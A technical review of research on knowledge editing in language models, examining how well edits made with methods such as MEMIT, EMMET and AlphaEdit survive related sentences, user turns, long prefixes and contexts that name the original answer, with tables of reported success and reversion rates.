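| The original answer | basketball | "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent." |
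| The new answer | soccer | "Many athletes transition from soccer to other sports when they retire." |
| An entity related to the subject | Magic Johnson | "Magic Johnson's impact on the game revolutionized how point guards play today." |
| An entity related to the original answer | FIBA | "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide." |
| An entity related to the new answer | football | "The football league has been a cornerstone of local entertainment for decades." |

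The categories overlap somewhat. Magic Johnson counts as an entity related to Jordan, but a sentence about point guards is effectively about basketball, so it also points to the original answer. Without the acronym, the FIBA sentence would fit the governing body of almost any sport. "Football" is the usual word for soccer in much of the world, so the last sentence comes close to supplying the new answer.

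Such hints help even the unedited Llama 3. It passed the test for the new answer in 1.3 percent of cases with no prefix, 13.0 percent after a new-related sentence and 40.1 percent after a sentence naming the new answer. Some of an edited model's success after these prefixes must therefore come from the prefix rather than the edit.

Park and colleagues print two full records that contain odd sentences. One changes the origin of the metal band Anaal Nathrakh from Birmingham to Philadelphia. The hop words for Birmingham include Yvonne Mosquito, a politician from the city. GPT-4o mini evidently misread her surname, because its sentence has her appearing in documentaries about tropical diseases. The other record concerns the singer Ronan Keating. Its hop words for Australia include "Avstralka", the Slovene word for an Australian woman, which GPT-4o mini described as a place with a diverse ecosystem.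 The record also lists Keating's original country as Australia, although he is Irish, so a model that knows his nationality would not return to "Australia" if the edit failed.

Sentences like these make CHED less realistic, but they probably don't exaggerate the harm, because a remark about tropical diseases is unlikely to make a model answer "Birmingham".

GPT-4o mini also rated how coherently each of its own prefixes led into the fact, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average over the six kinds was 3.4. Sentences naming the subject scored 4.57, while the related-entity sentences scored 3.37 for the subject, 3.33 for the original answer and 2.80 for the new one. Park and colleagues accept the lower coherence as a consequence of using rare words, and argue that an edit should hold whatever text comes before it. In the main test, the sentences related to the new answer did the least damage for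 most editors, despite being the least coherent of the related-entity sentences. This is evidence against the idea that awkward sentences simply confuse the model, though the hints these sentences contain may hide some confusion.

### Results for five editors

For the main test, Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits with each method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Besides MEMIT, PMET and EMMET, they tested JEEP, which changes both lower and higher layers, and FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer on the new answer. The table gives success rates on Llama 3, in percent, under their 50-token rule. General ability is the average score on five tests: commonsense questions, trivia, predicting the last word of a passage, the MMLU exam and writing code.

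| Method | No prefix | Subject-related | Original-related | New-related | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 88.0 | 47.1 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 76.3 | 48.5 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 72.1 | 45.9 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 67.1 | 63.7 | 65.8 | 16.6 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 93.4 | 7.4 |

With MEMIT, 9.1 percent of the edits fail without a prefix. The failure rate triples to 27.3 percent after one short original-related sentence, which usually doesn't mention the original answer. A subject-related sentence roughly doubles the baseline rate, and a new-related one raises it by about three points. Naming the original answer outright does far more harm, lowering success to 46.4 percent. MEMIT scores 73.2 percent on CounterFact's paraphrased prompts, so an original-related sentence lowers success about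 as much as rewording the question does.

All five editors did worst after original-related sentences on both models, but the size of the drop varied a lot. On Mistral, MEMIT fell from 86.5 to 71.0 percent, PMET from 81.6 to 56.7, and JEEP from 73.7 to 35.1. JEEP lost more than half of its successful edits there, although on Llama 3 it lost about as many points as MEMIT. JEEP's edits on Mistral were very fragile even though it preserved the model's general ability better than the other editors did, at 51.0 after editing against 51.4 before.

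EMMET's edits severely damaged Llama 3, even though prefixes barely affected the edits themselves. The edited model answered 0.9 percent of the commonsense questions correctly, when guessing among the five options would give about 20 percent. It scored zero on predicting last words and on writing code. It gave the right answer about other subjects 14.7 percent of the time, down from 48.1 percent before editing. Prefixes may have had little effect because the model could no longer make much use of anything in the prompt.

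FT-M did similar damage on Llama 3. The paper's measure of repetition, which counts repeated words and phrases, averaged 128.9 for FT-M and 11.1 for the unedited model. One printed output with a count of 130 repeats a sentence about the ambassador of India to China until it runs out of tokens, and FT-M's outputs were probably similar. A model that repeats the new answer in a loop passes the test under the 50-token rule.

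However, damage to the model doesn't fully explain EMMET's results. EMMET also ruined Mistral, where general ability fell to 15.3, but there its success rate dropped from 83.1 to 74.3 percent after original-related sentences. On the older GPT-J, EMMET had the highest success rate after those sentences, 79.2 percent against 69.3 for MEMIT, and the model's trivia score fell only from 32.7 to 29.7. EMMET's exact constraint may make edits hold better, but the Llama 3 figures aren't good evidence for that.

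### Success rates and the original answer

CHED's success rates don't separate reversions from other failures, but original-related sentences do more harm than new-related ones, which suggests reversion. If any extra sentence distracted the model equally, the two kinds would do equal harm at the same length.

But two other things could produce the same gap. New-related sentences sometimes lead the model to the new answer, as the unedited model's 13.0 percent shows. An original-related sentence may also lead the model to mention the original answer after answering correctly, which the 50-token rule counts as a failure.

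Later text does seem to matter. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens, and MEMIT's success rate after original-related sentences was 86.5 percent, compared with 72.7 percent under the 50-token rule. So about half of the failures under the 50-token rule appear only after the tenth token. These will include both harmless mentions and real contradictions, like the edited model that put Melilla in both Europe and Africa, but the published results don't separate the two.

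A later test on CHED also suggests that related sentences weaken edits. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) found that MEMIT succeeded in 70.4 percent of cases after original-related sentences and AlphaEdit in 87.9 percent. On Llama 3 prompts without a prefix, their success rates were 76.2 and 97.3 percent. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the added sentences lowered MEMIT's success rate by about 6 points, roughly a third of the drop in the original CHED test, and AlphaEdit's by about 9.

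Their usual scoring rule could explain the smaller drop. It requires every token of the new answer to be the model's most probable choice, and anything the model writes afterwards doesn't count. The comparison is shaky, though, because the paper doesn't state which model or scoring rule it used for CHED. The paper also kept only facts that the model knew before editing, and it spread MEMIT's changes over five layers, while the original test changed only one.

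### A thousand edits in one model

Park and colleagues made all 1,000 edits before testing any of them and did not also test the edits one at a time. Some of the failures could therefore come from general damage to the model that makes it worse at handling any preceding text.

LAMBADA, one of the general-ability tests, measures whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires using the earlier sentences. Editing with MEMIT lowered the score modestly, from 31.0 to 28.7 on Llama 3 and from 55.5 to 48.5 on Mistral. PMET and JEEP raised it slightly on Llama 3. But LAMBADA doesn't test what happens when the text supports a different answer from the one in the model's memory.

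Anand measured that conflict in September 2026, on facts that no one had edited, as the difference between the log probabilities of the rival answer and the remembered one:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\mathrm{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\mathrm{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

Here *q* is the question, *c* is the passage, $y_{\mathrm{mem}}$ is the remembered answer and $y_{\mathrm{alt}}$ is the rival. A positive *M* means the model prefers the rival. Both MEMIT and a cautious form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, narrowed the spread of *M* across facts. After 1,000 LoRA edits, the spread on false passages fell to 64 percent of its original size, while the model's MMLU score did not change.

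The narrower spread came with more errors among the model's most confident decisions. Anand ranked the decisions by how strongly the model preferred one answer, and the LoRA edits raised the error rate in the top quarter from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. A system that answers only when it is confident would be wrong much more often, and the exam score would not show the increase.

General damage to the model doesn't explain the change in ranking, because random weight changes that cut the MMLU score to about 37 percent disturbed the ranking less than MEMIT did. It may explain a separate shift toward the passage's answer. MEMIT moved the median preference 1.69 units in that direction, and random changes that lowered the MMLU score slightly more than MEMIT did moved it 1.25 units.

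It's unclear how far this applies to CHED. Anand's passages state an answer, whereas most related-entity sentences don't, and an edited fact may respond to context differently from an unedited one. Anand also edited differently, applying MEMIT in ten batches of 100 across five layers. When he restored only one layer's share of the change, the spread of *M* hardly changed. The MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in the CHED test were all in a single layer, which could mean less of this harm. But that layer contained the entire edit, so its change may have been larger than any single layer's share in Anand's test.

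The effect of 1,000 edits can vary widely between tests. MEMIT reduced Mistral to chance on MMLU in Anand's test, but only lowered Mistral's score from 60.8 to 55.6 percent in the CHED test. The SUIT paper by Park and colleagues found that batch size strongly affects the result on Llama 3. MEMIT succeeded on 76.2 percent of the bare prompts when it made the edits in ten batches of 100, but on none when it made them in a hundred batches of ten.

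General damage to the model can't easily explain the CHED results on its own, because the same edited model scored 88.0 percent after one kind of sentence and 72.7 percent after another. The damage may well have made the model more sensitive to both kinds, however. Running CHED with one edit at a time would settle whether it did.

### CounterFact+ and spillover to other subjects

An earlier benchmark, CounterFact+, also adds text before a prompt, but it tests for nearly the opposite problem. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether an edit changes answers about other subjects. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact+ states the edited fact, then asks for the native language of Montesquieu, which should still be French. (Park and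 colleagues describe the benchmark the other way round, as placing other facts before the edited one.)

The idea came from what Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call "loud facts". After they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The usual test for side effects misses this because its prompts never mention the edited subject.

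They made single edits to GPT-2 and GPT-J and counted how often the true answer about the other subject stayed more probable than the edit's new answer. On GPT-J, adding the edited fact to the prompt lowered this share from 82 to 40 percent with MEMIT and from 79 to 33 percent with ROME. The share also fell in the unedited model, from 83 to 63 percent, probably because a model is more likely to produce "English" after the word appears in the prompt. The edits therefore account for roughly half of the drop. With constrained fine-tuning, the share fell only from 79 to 54 percent, so this method was slightly behind MEMIT on the ordinary test but well ahead of it on CounterFact+.

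A second measure compares the probabilities that the edited and unedited models assign to every possible next word. It can detect changes that a comparison of two answers misses, such as a higher probability for "Vatican" after the Louvre edit. On GPT-J, adding the prefix made this difference more than ten times larger for MEMIT and about 60 percent larger for fine-tuning.

These models are old, and the prefix both names the edited subject and states the new fact, so the main results don't show which of the two causes the spillover. But the benchmark does test for spillover to other subjects when text precedes the prompt, and CHED doesn't. An edit that makes a model give the new answer too readily could score very well on CHED, and Park and colleagues check for side effects on other subjects only with prompts that have no preceding text.

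Even with those bare prompts, AlphaEdit preserved only 31.0 percent of the neighbouring facts that Llama 3 had known, despite its high scores on CHED, according to the SUIT paper by Park and colleagues. Their own editor, SUIT, limits each edit to the parts of the key and value that seem specific to that edit. It preserved 74.2 percent of the neighbouring facts and still scored 91.2 percent after original-related sentences, so an edit can withstand a related sentence without changing so many neighbouring facts.

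## How relevance, length and speaker change the failure rate

A sentence about FIBA placed before a prompt about Michael Jordan names an entity tied to basketball, keeps the text on the general topic of sport, and adds about 14 tokens to the prompt. Any of these could explain why an edit fails. Park and colleagues tried to separate them by removing or replacing parts of CHED's sentences. They ran most of these tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with MEMIT. They also tested whether it matters that the sentence comes from a user. Other groups have measured the effect of long unrelated text.

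### Rare and common entities

In the trial that was the basis for favoring rare entities in CHED, rare entities tied to the original answer cut MEMIT's success rate to 72.7 percent, while common ones left it at 88.0. Rarity made little difference for entities tied to the subject, with success at 82.2 percent for rare entities and 83.7 for common ones. The rate for common ones is still 7 points below the rate with no prefix, although Park and colleagues write that common entities cause no meaningful decrease.

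The way Wikidata links its entries may explain the difference. Four of the five most frequent entities in the collection are old Russian encyclopedias. These have articles on countries, cities and languages, which are typical answers in CounterFact, but not on most modern singers or companies, which are typical subjects. A common entity tied to "French" may therefore be an encyclopedia, which has little to do with French. A common entity tied to a subject is more likely to be a country or a language, and so closer to the original answer. For example, one entity tied to the band Anaal Nathrakh is the United Kingdom, and the original answer is Birmingham. If this is right, the 88.0 percent figure measures the effect of nearly irrelevant sentences rather than mildly relevant ones.

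### The entity and the rest of the sentence

Park and colleagues also shortened each sentence to the entity's name, so the whole prefix might be "Magic Johnson". The names lowered the success rate about as much as the full sentences did. When the entity was tied to the original answer, success was 73.2 percent with names and 72.7 percent with sentences. For entities tied to the subject or the new answer, the two rates differed by less than half a point.

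The names average 3 tokens and the sentences 14, yet the names lowered success just as much. The main cause can't be the oddness of beginning a text with a bare name, because names tied to the new answer are just as odd and lowered success by less than 3 points.

Two further tests kept the prefix at sentence length. One replaced the entity with a random word, and the other used a random sentence. Here the edit had to hold for only the first 10 tokens of output, rather than 50. The table gives MEMIT's success rates, in percent, for sentences about the original answer and their replacements.

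| Prefix | Plain text | User turn |
|---|---|---|
| Original-related sentence | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Random word in place of the entity | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the entity matters more than the rest of the sentence. This holds when the sentence is in a user turn, where replacing the entity restores 11.3 of the 13.5 points that a random sentence restores. In plain text, replacing the entity restores only 1.7 of 5.9 points. The 1.7 points may be noise, because results for random sentences varied by 2.2 points, from 92.4 to 94.6 percent, when the test was run once for each of the three kinds of related sentence, which should not affect a random sentence.

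The average probability of the new answer, which doesn't depend on how much output the researchers checked, follows a similar pattern for plain text. It was 70.6 percent after the original-related sentence, 70.0 percent with a random word and 78.0 percent after a random sentence.

A name alone does full damage, yet removing it from the sentence helps little, possibly because the rest of the sentence gives the same hint. Without "FIBA", the example still mentions international competitions and fair play among teams, which points to sport. Either the name or the remaining words might be enough on their own. The difference between the tests may also contribute, because the bare-name test checked 50 tokens of output and the removal test checked only 10. If a name mostly brings back the original answer late in the output, the 10-token test would miss this.

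The pattern also varies by editor. In plain text, PMET's success rose from 66.0 percent to 69.9 with a random word and 71.8 with a random sentence. JEEP's rates in the same three conditions were 62.6, 61.3 and 64.0 percent, so relevance made almost no difference to its success within the first 10 tokens.

### Sentences in a user turn

Chat models read conversations with markers that show which words came from the user and which from the assistant. For the user-turn test, Park and colleagues presented the sentence as a user's message and started the assistant's reply with the prompt. In the plain-text test, the prompt followed the sentence without markers.

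Putting original-related sentences in a user turn nearly doubled MEMIT's failure rate, from 13.5 to 26.1 percent. Relevance doesn't explain all of this increase, since success also fell by about 5 points when the user's message was a random sentence. The chat format itself may cause that loss, because MEMIT computes each edit on plain text, without chat markers.

In the user turn, subject-related and new-related sentences lowered the score by 4.6 and 3.3 points, about as much as random ones. Only the original-related sentences lowered it clearly more, by 12.6 points. These sentences also lowered the other editors' scores, from 66.0 to 54.2 percent for PMET, from 62.6 to 56.7 for JEEP and from 93.1 to 91.1 for EMMET.

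Park and colleagues suggest that training a model to serve users makes it attend too much to what users write. Another possible explanation is that a reply in a conversation normally addresses the message before it. If a user mentions FIBA and the reply begins "Michael Jordan is a professional", basketball is a natural continuation. In plain text, the same two sentences could be separate items in a list. Park and colleagues call their plain-text condition an assistant context, but nothing in that text identifies a speaker. Putting the FIBA sentence in an earlier assistant turn, with the same markers, would help to show whether the speaker matters.

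People usually put questions to chatbots in user turns, so CHED's main results may understate the failure rate for that use. It is unclear by how much, because the user-turn test checked only 10 tokens.

Edits can fail more often as user turns accumulate, though the evidence doesn't separate the number of turns from their content. In their study of politicians' views, Cao and colleagues asked about 200 edited opinions and then challenged the model's answer twice. The edits held less well with each turn. But both challenges stated the politician's real position, so repeating the original answer may have caused the decline.

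### Failures after the tenth token

In plain text, checking 50 tokens instead of 10 lowers MEMIT's success rate by 13.8 points after original-related sentences, 7.4 points after subject-related ones and 0.7 points after new-related ones. The topic of the prefix apparently still affects the text well after the model has given its answer. If a longer output only gave the model more chances to mention the original answer, the three drops should be more alike.

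Some of these late failures are probably as harmless as the Lespert output. Park and colleagues print other examples, also from prompts with no prefix. One edit changes Guillaume Durand's position from bishop to pope. The model answers "pope" and then calls him the bishop of Rome, a title every pope holds. Another edit changes the language that people in Colombia understand from Spanish to English. The model answers "English", then recommends learning some Spanish because it is the official language. This is closer to a real reversion, though the two statements are compatible. In both outputs, the original answer appears only after the tenth word.

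Late failures also occur without a prefix, so measuring how many a prefix causes requires the no-prefix success rate at 10 tokens, which Park and colleagues don't report. At 50 tokens, an original-related sentence lowers success by 18.2 points. If the missing rate were 90.9 percent, the same as the no-prefix rate at 50 tokens, 4.4 of those points would come from the first 10 tokens and 13.8 from later text. If it were 100 percent, 13.5 points would come from the first 10 tokens and 4.7 from later text. Late failures therefore account for roughly a quarter to three quarters of the drop.

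This calculation assumes that the new answer appears within 10 tokens if it appears at all. But after new-related sentences, JEEP scored 69.5 percent on the shorter check and 72.1 percent on the longer one, so the model must sometimes have given the new answer later.

### A prefix of 512 unrelated tokens

Yan and colleagues tested much longer text unrelated to the edit, using random 512-token stretches of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They made one edit at a time, to facts that the model already got right. An edit succeeded if the new answer was the model's most probable output. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits that succeeded without and with the long text.

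| Editor | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 → 89.8 | 99.9 → 94.6 | 99.6 → 94.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 → 92.3 | 99.7 → 95.0 | 99.6 → 97.6 |
| EMMET | 99.7 → 83.7 | 99.8 → 92.0 | 99.8 → 96.2 |

The losses on zsRE questions were more than twice as large for every editor and model in the table. On Llama-2-7B, ROME fell from 92.1 to 68.2 percent and EMMET from 86.6 to 52.1 percent.

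EMMET did worst on Llama-2 and Mistral, although on Llama 3 its edits withstood CHED's sentences better than any other editor's. This supports the suspicion that its CHED scores on Llama 3 came from damage to the model after 1,000 edits. With a single edit, EMMET imposes the same kind of exact condition as ROME, so the gap between them here probably comes from implementation details.

Ma and colleagues also made single CounterFact edits to a 7B version of Llama-2 and tested them with passages of roughly similar length, so their results are a useful comparison. ROME lost 44 points after a related passage in their experiments, but 10 after unrelated text in this study. MEMIT lost 19 points after a related passage and 7 after unrelated text. The two studies scored the output differently, but the gap for ROME is large enough that relevance is probably the main reason for it.

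CHED's sentences of at most 20 words also harmed MEMIT's edits more than 512 unrelated tokens did. This comparison is weaker because the CHED test used a newer model, involved 1,000 edits, included facts the model may not have known, and applied the stricter 50-token rule.

### From 5 to 200 tokens

At least one study has varied prefix length directly. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to edit 200 CounterFact facts at once, then placed unrelated text of different lengths before the prompts. An unedited model wrote this text from opening words such as "The" or "However". For example, "To make a cake, you" came before a question about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. The table shows how often, in percent, the new answer was the most probable one.

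| Prefix length | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| 5 tokens | 84.2 | 90.4 |
| 10 tokens | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| 50 tokens | 77.4 | 85.1 |

On both models, the first 5 tokens did more harm than the next 45. This is surprising because MEMIT computes its edits using similar short prefixes.

In a second test, success continued to fall as the text grew longer, from 84.8 percent at 5 tokens to 66.5 percent at 200 on Llama-2, and from 94.2 to 82.3 percent on DeepSeek. The two tests' results for DeepSeek at 5 tokens differ by almost 4 points, so small differences between lengths don't mean much. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT lost only about 4 points over the same range.

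MEMIT scored 77.4 percent on Llama-2 after 50 unrelated tokens here, and 92.3 percent after 512 in the test by Yan and colleagues. Length can't explain this gap. The two tests used essentially the same model, source of facts and scoring rule, and differed mainly in the number of edits, which was 200 here and one in Yan's test.

Other results from Dai and colleagues also suggest that many edits make a model more sensitive to prefixes. With 5-token prefixes on Llama-2, MEMIT succeeded every time after 1 or 10 edits, 96.2 percent of the time after 100, and 50.0 percent after 1,000. Without a prefix, it succeeded 86.8 percent of the time after 1,000 edits. A few irrelevant words lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points after 200 edits and 37 after 1,000.

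This sensitivity varies greatly between models, however. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT's success with 5-token prefixes was 25.0 percent on Llama-2 but 93.8 percent on Llama-3-8B. Short irrelevant text seems to have little effect on Llama 3, even after many more edits than CHED used, so the number of edits is a less likely explanation for CHED's results, which also come from Llama 3.

Some facts are also far more fragile than others. Dai and colleagues gave each fact a misalignment score, which is high when the other edited facts with similar keys tend not to be the ones with similar value changes. On Llama-2, edits to the ten facts with the highest scores succeeded 46 percent of the time with 5-token prefixes and 45 percent with 50-token ones. For the ten with the lowest scores, the rates were 94 and 90 percent. Only three of the 200 edits had failed without a prefix, so at least seven of the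 ten fragile ones had worked on the bare prompt. For these ten facts, the presence of a prefix mattered much more than its length.

### Reversion, length and distance

Dai and colleagues measured whether the new answer survived, but not what replaced it when it didn't. Yan and colleagues report reversion rates, but only for their standard tests without the long text. No one seems to have measured how often the original answer returns as ordinary text gets longer.

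The closest evidence to such a curve comes from prefixes that are not ordinary text. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of vectors, each fed directly into the model in place of one token, to bring back the original answers across many edits. They tested it on 1,000 edited facts not used in training and counted how often the edited model's top prediction matched the one it gave before editing.

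| Prefix length in vectors | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 54% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| 8 | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| 16 | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| 64 | 77% | 72% | 58% |

A single trained vector restored the earlier prediction for more than half of the facts, so even a very short prefix can undo most edits. The drop at length 64 on Llama 3 probably means the longer prefix was harder to train. It is weak evidence of how natural text of that length would affect edits.

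Long preceding text can also help an edit. Some methods teach a model a whole passage instead of a single triple. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited this way recall facts from later in the passage less well, and that putting the original preceding text back before the question restores recall. The model learned those facts together with the text before them. Recall in such cases depends on how closely the text at test time matches the text used for the edit.

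The effect of distance between a distracting sentence and the prompt also seems untested. A test could keep a single CHED sentence and add unrelated text between it and the prompt. Placing the same text before the sentence instead would separate the effect of distance from that of total length.

A related design has already worked on unedited models. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve a number from a text containing 50 distracting sentences. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero as more of these sentences were made near-copies of the one with the answer. With 20, 50 and 100 distractors, all near-copies, accuracy was 0, 7 and 0 percent, so their similarity to the answer sentence mattered far more than their number. Each figure seems to come from only about 15 trials, and the model was looking for a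 fact in the text rather than recalling an edited one.

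## Contexts that contain the original answer

In most of the experiments so far, the text before the prompt did not contain the original answer. Edits fail much more often when the text includes it. These failures are also harder to interpret, because the model may only be copying the answer from the text.

Xie and colleagues put the original answer in every prefix they tested. They call an edit "superficial" if the model gives the new answer to a bare prompt but the original answer after such a prefix. With $f'$ for the edited model, $x$ for the prompt and $a$ for the prefix, the two conditions are

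$$f'(x) = o^*, \qquad f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts. In their example, the edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited Llama 3 completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. It returns to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

### Three prefixes and seven editors

Xie and colleagues used three kinds of prefix:

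- Summary: up to three sentences from Wikipedia about the original answer (here, Joe Biden).
- Repetition: the original answer, written out several times.
- Question: a question that states the original fact, such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" Another language model wrote these.

They tested seven editors, including r-ROME, a version of ROME modified so that repeated edits don't make the model collapse. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact. The bare-prompt column gives the percentage of edits in the summary test that made the new answer more probable than the original. The other columns give the percentage of cases in which the model predicted the original answer.

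| Editor | Bare prompt: new answer preferred | Summary: original returns | Repetition: original returns | Question: original returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| MEND | 98.31 | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| ROME | 100 | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| r-ROME | 96.61 | 54.95 | 64.39 | 40.48 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 94.92 | 70.33 | 66.67 | 39.29 |
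| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

Fine-tuning and MEND had the lowest rates after repetition, but they did the most damage to other facts. The model still preferred the true answer about neighbouring subjects in 34 to 52 percent of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the test set, compared with 40 to 51 percent after MEND and 83 to 85 percent after ROME.

AlphaEdit's high rates are surprising, because most of its edits held after CHED's sentences about related entities. Contexts that name the original answer may be a much harder test for AlphaEdit, but the two studies also chose their cases very differently.

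### Cases chosen because they reverted

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which an edit had already reverted, so the rates in the table don't show how often edits revert in general. They started with facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited them with ROME, added the prefixes, and kept the cases in which the original answer came back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and combined the results, which gave them 1,011 cases from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE. They don't report how many cases they tried, so the overall rate can't be calculated from their figures.

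This selection also sets a minimum for the rates. Each case had to revert under at least one of ROME, MEMIT and MEND, so if the final test repeated the same edits, the rates for these three editors should add up to at least 100 percent, an average of about 33 percent. After the question prefix, the individual rates are 34 to 38 percent and add up to 109 percent, which is close to that minimum. The rates could have been the same even if only one edit in a hundred reverted overall.

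A total of 109 percent also means that about nine in ten of these cases reverted under only one of the three editors. Reversion therefore seems to depend on how the editor changed the weights as well as on what the prefix contains. If the question alone undid any edit, we would expect the same cases to fail under all three editors.

The selection did not use AlphaEdit or PMET, yet they had the highest reversion rates after the summary and the repetition. This suggests that their edits to Llama 3 were less resistant to these prefixes than ROME's or MEMIT's. But the sets are small. The summary percentages fit a total of 91 cases, so ROME's 54.95 percent is probably 50 reversions and MEMIT's 52.75 percent is probably 48. That difference is too small to mean anything, but AlphaEdit's 66 reversions are harder to attribute to chance.

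The editors rank differently on other models. After the summary, MEMIT had the lowest reversion rate of the seven editors on Qwen2.5-7B, at 34.52 percent. On Qwen2.5-14B, its rate was 74.21 percent, the second highest of the six tested. The cases seem to have been selected separately for each model, so these figures can't show whether the larger model is more prone to reversion.

The zsRE results need even more caution because some of the sets are tiny. The summary results for Qwen2.5-14B cover 22 cases. With MEMIT, the model predicted the original answer in 7 of them, but the original answer was more probable than the new one in 21.

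### CHED's sentences that name an answer

CHED is a better guide to how often mentioning the original answer undoes an edit, because Park and colleagues did not use failed edits to choose its facts. Some of its sentences contain the original answer, and others contain the new one. The table gives success rates in percent after 1,000 edits.

| Editor | Llama 3: no prefix | Llama 3: original named | Llama 3: new named | Mistral: no prefix | Mistral: original named | Mistral: new named |
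|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3 | 0.4 | 40.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 36.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 41.5 | 76.3 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 35.9 | 82.3 | 73.7 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 55.3 | 36.6 | 42.1 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 95.3 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 85.2 |

Adding one sentence to the context that names the original answer roughly halves MEMIT's success rate on Llama 3. On Mistral, JEEP loses more than 50 points. FT-M and EMMET lose less on Llama 3, but those edits had badly damaged the model.

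The 50-token rule makes these losses look larger than they are, because a prefix that names the original answer makes the model more likely to mention it later in a harmless way. For example, after a sentence about basketball, the edited model might write that Michael Jordan is a professional soccer player who also played basketball at school, which the rule would score as a failure.

Park and colleagues didn't report the 10-token check for sentences that name an answer, so it's unclear how much of MEMIT's 53.6 percent failure rate comes from mentions of the original answer after the tenth token. With sentences about related entities, about half of its failures appeared only after that point. The share could well be higher when the sentence names an answer, since the word is already in the text.

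Naming the new answer doesn't always help. On Llama 3, it raises JEEP's success by about 9 points, but on Mistral it lowers it by the same amount, and three of the other four editors also do worse. An added sentence apparently does some harm on Mistral even when it contains the new answer. Sentences naming the new answer also fit their prompts less well. GPT-4o mini rated their coherence 2.75 out of 5 on average, against 3.85 for sentences naming the original answer.

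### Copying a word or recalling a fact

If the edited model answers "Apple" after a prefixed question that mentions Apple, there are two main explanations. The prefix may have helped the model recall the old fact about Tim Cook, or the model may have copied "Apple" from the prefix, as it might have copied "Google" if the question had named Google.

Results from the unedited models in the CHED test show that copying could be a large part of the effect. Naming the new answer in the prefix raises unedited Llama 3's score from 1.3 to 40.1 percent. This model had not been edited to say that Michael Jordan plays soccer, so it must be copying the word from the prefix.

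This increase of 38.8 points is close to the 44.5 points MEMIT loses when the prefix contains the original answer. On Mistral, the unedited model gains 31.6 points and MEMIT loses 36.0. Judging by these figures alone, an edited fact is only slightly easier to override than one the model learned in training.

This comparison is rough, and its biases run in different directions. CounterFact includes facts that a model may never have known, and a wrong word should displace a weak memory more easily than a strong one, so the unedited figures may exaggerate how easily a well-known fact is displaced. But the scoring exaggerates the weakness of the edits, because the unedited model passes only if it gives the new answer and never mentions the original, while one stray mention is enough to make the edited model fail.

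The edits in the CHED test may also have made the model more likely to copy than the unedited model. Anand found that many MEMIT edits shifted a model toward the answer in a passage, even on unedited facts.

Copying can't easily explain the effect of related-entity sentences, because most of them don't contain the original answer, though they can still suggest it. Sentences about entities related to the original answer lower MEMIT's success by 18.2 points. Here too, an unedited model shows an effect of broadly similar size, with sentences about entities related to the new answer raising Llama 3's score by 11.7 points.

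#### Misprimed questions

Researchers knew about this weakness before ROME existed. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, put a wrong word and a question mark before fill-in-the-blank sentences. They called this "mispriming", after priming experiments in psychology, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. In their main example, BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, completed "Birds can ___" with "fly" but "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk".

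They used only questions that BERT had answered correctly, so the added text caused any wrong answers afterwards. The table shows how far accuracy fell on the largest group of questions, which covers 7,034 facts.

| Text before "Munich is located in" | Example | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1 |
| A correct answer to another question of the same type | "Somalia?" | 48.3 |
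| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 59.9 |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 short neutral sentences | "Prussia?" and remarks such as "Good to know." | 41.2 |

A word of the right type did more than twice the harm of a random word, and a wrong answer that BERT already rated as probable did the most. An edited model is likely to rate the original answer as probable too, since it is the right type of word and may still rank highly if the edit only suppressed the old fact. A surviving memory could make the original answer easier to copy from the context, so both memory and copying could contribute to the same output.

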